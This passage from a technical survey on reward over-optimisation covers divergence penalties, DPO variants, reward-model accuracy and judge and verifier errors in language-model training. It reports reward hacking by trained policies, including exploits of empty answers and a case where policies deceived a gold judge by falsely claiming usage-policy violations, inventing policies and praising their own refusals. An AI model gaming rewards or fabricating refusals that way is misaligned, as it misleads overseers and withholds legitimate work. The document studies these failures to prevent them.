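where $W$ is the part of the proxy uncorrelated with $T$, and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training can raise the average of $W$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, again by Cauchy-Schwarz. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Suppose the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8. If the proxy rises by one standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If the proxy rises by two standard deviations at a divergence of 16, the lower bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen. With a weaker proxy, at a correlation of 0.3, the bound guarantees a rise in the true reward only if the proxy's gain exceeds 95% of the largest gain possible at that divergence.

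The bound covers systematic errors as well as noise, since the correlation is the only property of the error it uses. A developer would have to estimate that correlation from trusted labels on the starting policy's behaviour.

For agents that act over many steps, the researchers measure divergence by how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, not just by its choices within each situation. The difference matters in one of their tasks, where an agent controls a simulated patient's insulin and the proxy puts too much weight on the drug's price. Giving slightly less insulin at every step hardly changes the agent's choices, but over time it moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In a traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and without a divergence penalty the agent's cars learned to block a motorway on-ramp to keep traffic on the motorway flowing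 freely.

The table gives the true reward (higher is better), with traffic and insulin in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic policy | Insulin | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on choices | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
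| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | (same as on choices) |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | |

Most of the improvement came from applying the penalty to situations, and using chi-squared added less. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on situations did best, at −10.24. A language model that gives one answer per prompt has no later situations to reach, and in that setting the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The researchers reported each penalty at the strength that gave the best true reward, but a developer normally couldn't observe the true reward.

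### Pessimism in direct preference training

DPO has a KL penalty built in. Rearranging the best policy under that penalty gives $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss removes the reward model and leaves

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}\right) - \beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

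with $\phi(z)=\log z$. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change this to $\phi(z) = z+\log z$, which corresponds to using KL and chi-squared penalties together. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, an answer can become up to roughly 11 times as likely, compared with about 22,000 times under KL alone.

One of their examples shows the effect of the limit. The preference data contain no comparisons involving two rare answers, and the learned reward happens to rank them in the wrong order. The last two columns give the best policies at $\beta=0.1$.

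| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Before training | KL | KL and chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, fairly good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Familiar, bad | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 2% |

The average true reward starts at 0.30. It falls to 0.03 with the KL penalty alone but rises to 0.36 with both penalties. A stronger KL penalty also helps here, giving 0.33 at $\beta=0.5$, but Huang and colleagues construct harder cases in which no KL strength does well.

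They also prove that, with enough data, their method does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover. DPO's guarantee, by contrast, requires the data to cover every policy it might learn. The proof assumes that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, so it addresses gaps in the data but not biased labels.

In a test on summaries, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with each method, and GPT-4o compared the results with a baseline.

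| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | DPO win rate | Win rate with chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The methods were nearly equal with DPO's usual settings (first row). The chi-squared term mainly prevented the damage from training too long or with too weak a penalty.

Huang and colleagues' guarantee also requires the answers in the data to come from the starting policy. Many preference datasets contain answers from other companies' models, whose probabilities the developer can't compute. Barla and colleagues avoid this requirement by splitting the data into parts and training a policy on each. They then combine the policies by giving each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any policy assigns it, after an adjustment for each prompt. An answer therefore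 becomes likely only if every policy makes it likely.

On a dataset of this kind, the combined policy beat the starting model 76.1% of the time with Llama-3-8B and 87.2% with Mistral-7B. The chi-squared method's win rates were 70.7% and 82.8%. Barla and colleagues prove that their method avoids over-optimisation, but the proof covers only a finite list of prompts and answers and needs far more policies than they trained. For ten prompts with ten possible answers each, it requires 35 policies for 95% confidence. In the experiments, two or three worked best, because each extra policy leaves less data for the others.

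### Pessimism about single answers

A penalty on the whole policy discourages every unusual answer, including good ones that the reward model scores accurately. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of individual answers in best-of-n sampling. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's prediction error tends to be larger on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward.

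The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model when choosing from 512 answers. The small network learned only from answers to the school mathematics problems.

| Selection by | School mathematics | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus prediction error | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest prediction error | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

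On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. The method partly offsets the harm the reward model does there, and a developer wouldn't know in advance when to ignore the reward model. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In an example that Yu and colleagues discuss, the answer that the reward model ranked first was wrong and also wasn't in the required format.

Larger versions of the small network reproduced the features more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well.

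For reinforcement learning, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on whether each answer's advantage has the right sign. Many reward models turn an answer into a list of features $h$ and compute the score as $w\cdot h + b$. In a group of answers with average features $\bar h$, answer $j$ has the advantage $A_j = w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$. The smallest change to the weights $w$ that could reverse its sign has length

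$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

Training then multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 1, but their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the average, giving $\Delta$ values of 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the answer with more typical features keeps 60% of its advantage, while the unusual answer's advantage becomes −1, so training makes it less likely.

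A larger reward model judged the policies against human-written reference answers.

| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |

The correction helped most when the reward model was small. On summaries with Qwen2.5, a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. In the Pythia runs, ordinary training reached its highest true reward at a KL divergence of about 100. Stopping there would still have given a lower true reward than the corrected run had at the end.

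The correction did not replace the KL penalty. With a penalty strength of 0.001 instead of 0.01, true reward collapsed with or without the correction. The correction also offers little protection against errors the reward model makes with high confidence. If the model strongly favours long answers, a small change to its weights won't reverse that preference.

### When the penalty blocks real improvement

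A policy that solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts must move far from its starting point to solve it reliably. The chi-squared penalty that kept contentless answers at 0.07% would limit an equally rare correct proof just as strongly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two reasoning-model recipes that dropped the KL term, one of them on the grounds that a large departure is acceptable if it improves reasoning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, also omit it. Such recipes rely heavily on verifiers, whose errors may be harder to exploit than those of a learned reward model, so their success doesn't show that training against a weak judge would be safe without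 a penalty.

The penalty also does not separate right answers from wrong ones that earn the same reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that the penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change. Suppose a policy gives right answers 20% of the time and one kind of wrong answer 5% of the time, and the verifier accepts both but rejects everything else. The optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so a fifth of the accepted answers are wrong at every penalty strength. As the penalty weakens, accuracy rises towards a limit of 80%.

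Whether staying close to known behaviour helps depends on what training would do otherwise. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training with little or no penalty reduced the share of hacks among accepted answers by about 10 percentage points. A penalty of strength 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. But with the verifier that accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy collapsed, and keeping the mix of accepted answers at its starting point would have been far better.

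Gentler optimisation can also only delay the damage. A lower learning rate leaves the objective unchanged, so a policy that is learning to exploit the reward will still do so if training lasts long enough. A KL penalty does change the policy that training ends with, but weakening it to allow more improvement also allows more exploitation.

A conservative objective therefore protects best when the starting policy already gives good answers fairly often and the exploit is very rare. If right answers make up 20% of the starting policy's output and exploits 0.01%, and both earn full reward, the KL solution keeps right answers 2,000 times as common as exploits. If those frequencies were reversed, the same penalty would keep exploits more common by the same ratio. A developer can estimate both frequencies by reading a sample of the starting policy's answers, though an exploit that appears once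 in 10,000 answers will usually be missing from a sample of a few hundred.

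## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

A KL penalty discourages a rare correct proof as strongly as an equally rare exploit. Correcting the reward makes training favour the proof over the exploit, so the developer can then optimise harder. For example, re-rendering the robot's camera frames corrected the reward and removed most of the extra wrong-drawer failures without lowering success.

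Developers usually judge such a repair by accuracy, the share of verdicts or comparisons the reward model gets right. But accuracy is an average over a fixed set of answers, and training leads the policy to produce answers unlike those in the set.

### Low error and high regret

Fluri and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model with a small error on its training data can still lead to high regret. Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except empty ones, which the starting policy gives one time in a thousand. The last two columns give the best policies under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$.

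| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Before training | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% | 99% | 1% |
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 69.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |

The reward model's average error on the starting policy's answers is only 0.001. True reward rises from 0.27 to 0.89 with the stronger penalty but falls to 0.01 with the weaker one, so the regret there is almost as large as it can be. A reward model that added 0.2 to every answer's reward would have 200 times the average error but do no harm, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

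Average error does give a guarantee while the policy stays close to where it began. Let $e$ be the reward model's error on an answer, and suppose training makes no answer more than $C$ times as likely. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|e|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le C\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[|e|\big]$$

At $\beta=0.01$ empty answers become 987 times as likely, so the bound allows an average error of up to 0.987, and the policy's error reaches that limit. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves a related result. The best reward any method can achieve by choosing among sampled answers depends on the reward model's mean squared error and on how well the starting policy covers good answers.

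### When the likely answers score alike

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still train the policy very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, the variance of the scores that the policy's own answers to a prompt receive. The simplest policy has one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each answer $y$ and gives that answer a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. If $\bar r$ is the average reward, the gradient and its squared length are

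$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big), \qquad \sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2 \le \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

Low reward variance therefore makes the gradient weak, however well the reward model ranks the answers. For example, if right answers score 0.51 and wrong ones score 0.50, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be with scores of 1 and 0. For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$.

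They tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using a strong reward model in place of the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also made a flattened copy of the true reward, with the same ranking but scores closer together. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
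|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, flattened | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the flattened reward raised true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, a proxy even worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation means little because it comes from six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and flat. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

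High variance helped mostly by speeding up training. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised proxy reward the most, but it was inaccurate and true reward did not keep up.

The argument applies less directly to GRPO, which enlarges small gaps between scores by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Ties still provide no training signal, and when the gaps are tiny, the judge's errors may determine which answer scores highest.

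### How well benchmarks predict training

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model must usually pick the one correct answer out of four. They scored 113 reward models on it and then had each choose the best of 16 answers to problems from other tests. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.87. This selection method, called best-of-n, uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so one would expect accuracy to matter a great deal.

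Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Malik and colleagues trained a policy with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Those with very low scores produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well, provided that they suited the policy. Some of the top scorers had started from a different model than the policy, and these often failed to improve it at all. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own model instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

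Earlier work found both positive and negative correlations between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation, while *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative one among the top models on the first RewardBench. Large differences in accuracy do seem to predict policy quality. In a comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with at most 81% accuracy left the policy worse than it was at the start, while those with at least 92% improved it.

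Between such extremes, a less accurate judge can train a better policy. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares judges used to train the same policy on science questions. Four are probes, small classifiers that compute a verdict from a language model's internal state. Agreement measures how closely a judge's verdicts on single criteria match GPT-4o's, with 1 being perfect. GPT-4o also graded the policies, and the untrained policy scored 0.232.

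| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdict, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The probe that agreed best with GPT-4o trained the worst policy. The researchers suggest that the larger probes scored many answers near the maximum, which left GRPO little variation in reward to learn from. The comparison covers only one policy and one training set-up, so the exact order of the probes may not hold in other settings.

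Two judges can also agree on the verdict for different reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy separately against Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a model built for judging. The two judges scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's stated reasons with reference explanations. The reasons didn't match for 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In their example, a judge correctly prefers a kind reply to a cold one, but because the kind one has bullet points. A policy trained on that verdict could learn to write bullet points.

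Comparing one pair of judges isn't enough to show that bad reasons caused the collapse, and a judge's written reasons may not have determined its verdict. As further evidence, Lai and colleagues trained judges by rewarding a correct verdict only when the reasons also matched the reference. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, this cut the share of mismatched reasons on one benchmark from 46.9% to 29.2%, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 76%. They report that policies trained against such judges improved across several subjects. The method needs a reference explanation from a strong model for every training example.

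### A second opinion on rejected answers

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, so a cheap repair is to have a language model recheck only what the rule rejects. If the two make independent errors, the combined rates are

$$\rho^- = \rho^-_{\text{rule}}\,\rho^-_{\text{model}}, \qquad \rho^+ = \rho^+_{\text{rule}} + (1-\rho^+_{\text{rule}})\,\rho^+_{\text{model}}$$

The recheck lowers false negatives and raises false positives. In the MATH-500 results cited earlier, the rule rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The recheck would recover 8.7% of right answers, so it would raise $J$ only if it accepted fewer than 8.7% of wrong ones. Because the model accepts 33.6%, $J$ would fall from 0.90 to 0.65. On general science questions, where rules miss 42% to 65% of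 right answers, the same model would raise $J$.

The measured gains are modest. Rechecking with a small model, as Xu and colleagues did, raised accuracy by less than three points and added little time. According to Gupta and Joshi, the hybrid that Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%, and the policy exploited the version that used a fine-tuned model. xVerify classifies answers far better than the rule-based checker Math-Verify, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points.

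Another design uses a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, only on prompts where it is most needed. Policies have exploited such models when the models supplied the whole reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used the process reward model only when every answer in a group had failed, and the exploitation did not appear. Under this design, wrong answers can gain reward from the model only on prompts where no answer in the group is correct.

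### Training the judge on its false positives

If developers know which responses fool a judge, they can fine-tune it to reject them. In the runs by Li, Wu and Liu, this fine-tuning prevented any collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, while the median fell from 168 to 40. Most of the drop in the average therefore came from the few runs that had gone badly wrong.

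A new search found other strings that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policy did not find those strings in training, but it had only half a billion parameters, and a larger one might find them. Zhao and colleagues took a broader approach and trained a judge on solutions that were cut off after the opening and labelled as wrong. Its false positive rate on their contentless answers fell to about 0.1%. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has yet tested that judge in reinforcement learning.

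### Keeping the reward model up to date

If a reward model is trained only once, its training data becomes less representative of the policy's answers as the policy changes. Fresh labels on the policy's own answers help. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, switching all the reward model's training pairs to the policy's own answers raised accuracy on those answers from 58.7% to 66.0% and doubled the reward variance. But it lowered accuracy on the dataset's answers by 13 points, so the reward model would have scored worse on an ordinary benchmark.

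Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to update the reward model without new labels. Their reward model takes the policy's internal state as input along with the answer. After each training step, they use the highest- and lowest-scored answers in each group as a preference pair to update a small part of the reward model's network. A second term in the loss makes one answer's score stand out from the rest of its group. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised win rates on a dialogue benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0%, or by 2.9% to 6.1% after adjustment for length, with little extra computation.

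The main weakness is that the reward model produces its own labels. If it scores an exploit highest, the update widens the gap between the exploit and the other responses. Some of the gain may also come from a wider spread of scores, which would fit Razin and colleagues' findings, rather than from corrected errors.

If people are to supply labels, it makes sense to spend their time where the reward is most likely to be wrong. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for answers on which the starting policy and the reward model disagree. For several sampled answers to a prompt $x$, they compute

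$$\text{conflict}(x,y) = \left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over those answers. An answer that scores two standard deviations above average, but whose log-probability is one below, has a conflict of 3. Prompts whose average conflict passes a threshold go to the labeller, as long as the policy and reward model also rank the answers differently overall.

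They tested the method with deliberately narrow reward models and used GPT-4o or a stronger reward model in place of human labellers. The table shows results at the strictest threshold with the stronger reward model as labeller. A lower harm score is better.

| Labels | Harm score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Same number, chosen at random | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Highest conflict | −2.90 | 3.36 |

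Choosing what to label by conflict beat choosing at random in every setting they report. However, a stricter threshold also means fewer labels, and on the safety task even random labels worked far better when there were fewer (−0.64 compared with 2.27 at the loosest threshold). Targeting can't explain that improvement, so results may vary a lot between training runs. Gupta and Joshi cite separate evidence from a system that otherwise graded itself, where labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they chose them at random.

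Conflict also won't reveal an error that the policy and the reward model share. The robot already opened the wrong drawer fairly often, and Robometer already gave that a high score, so there was little disagreement between the two.

### Auditing labels and tests

When the labels are wrong, a reward model that follows them more accurately only rewards the wrong answers more consistently. Zhu and Kang found that none of the modified algorithms they tried made up for wrong labels, so the remaining option is to recheck them.

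Auditing tests can be cheap. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that used 16 sampled programs per task to predict where incomplete tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of these false positives. The policy may have benefited little, since these were the basic Python problems on which incomplete tests had barely affected accuracy. In another project, an automated loop repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. For agents that use tools, tightening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without reducing success.

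An audit covers only what somebody thought to examine. Alternating with a correct verifier during training covers more, but it requires such a verifier, and the policy in that experiment never lost its trigger.

### A better judge with a flawed rubric

All of these repairs except the audits aim at wrong verdicts. The medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues show how much correcting them helps. They tested the policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded with physician-written rubrics. The score with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the score with the strong judge was still rising at the end, when it reached 0.316. Yet judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong judge.

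Both results can be right. HealthBench also awards points for what an answer includes, so it may share the training rubric's preference for completeness over concision and accuracy. In that case, only improving the rubric addresses the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for policies trained with rubrics written without reference answers.

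A judge can also agree with a stronger judge when both are wrong. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used gpt-oss-120b as the gold-standard judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, some with reasoning before scoring and some without. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge differed much less in how well they agreed with the gold judge on fixed answers, but they produced very different results when used to train policies. Policies trained against judges that didn't reason lost gold score as their proxy reward rose, while those trained against reasoning judges reached very high gold scores.

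The policies had learned to deceive the gold judge too. They claimed that the request broke the usage policy, invented a policy that prohibited it, and added an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. This strategy also deceived GPT-4.1. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark, even though the researchers had already added a rule against manipulative answers to the scoring prompt.

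The reasoning judges were effective only when they were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning. They probably learned its blind spots along with its standards. If the developer had measured error as disagreement with the gold judge, these runs would have looked the best.

### Measuring errors on the policy's own answers

*Rubric Dropout* describes a workable routine for rubric training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the current policy's answers to questions outside the training set. The developer tracks the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met.

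Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers, and measure how much less likely those answers would be without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. Over four runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward from three frontier judges and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. It can suggest when to stop training, but it can't detect a bad rubric because it only measures how well the policy has learned to follow the rubric. To detect a bad rubric, someone has to compare answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric.

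For verifiers, Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training. The measurement at the end takes more work because the policy gives fewer wrong answers by then. Estimating a false-positive rate of about 5% to within two percentage points requires roughly 460 wrong answers. A policy that is wrong 80% of the time produces that many in about 570 attempts, but one that is wrong 10% of the time needs about 4,600, and a trusted checker has to review every attempt to find the wrong ones.
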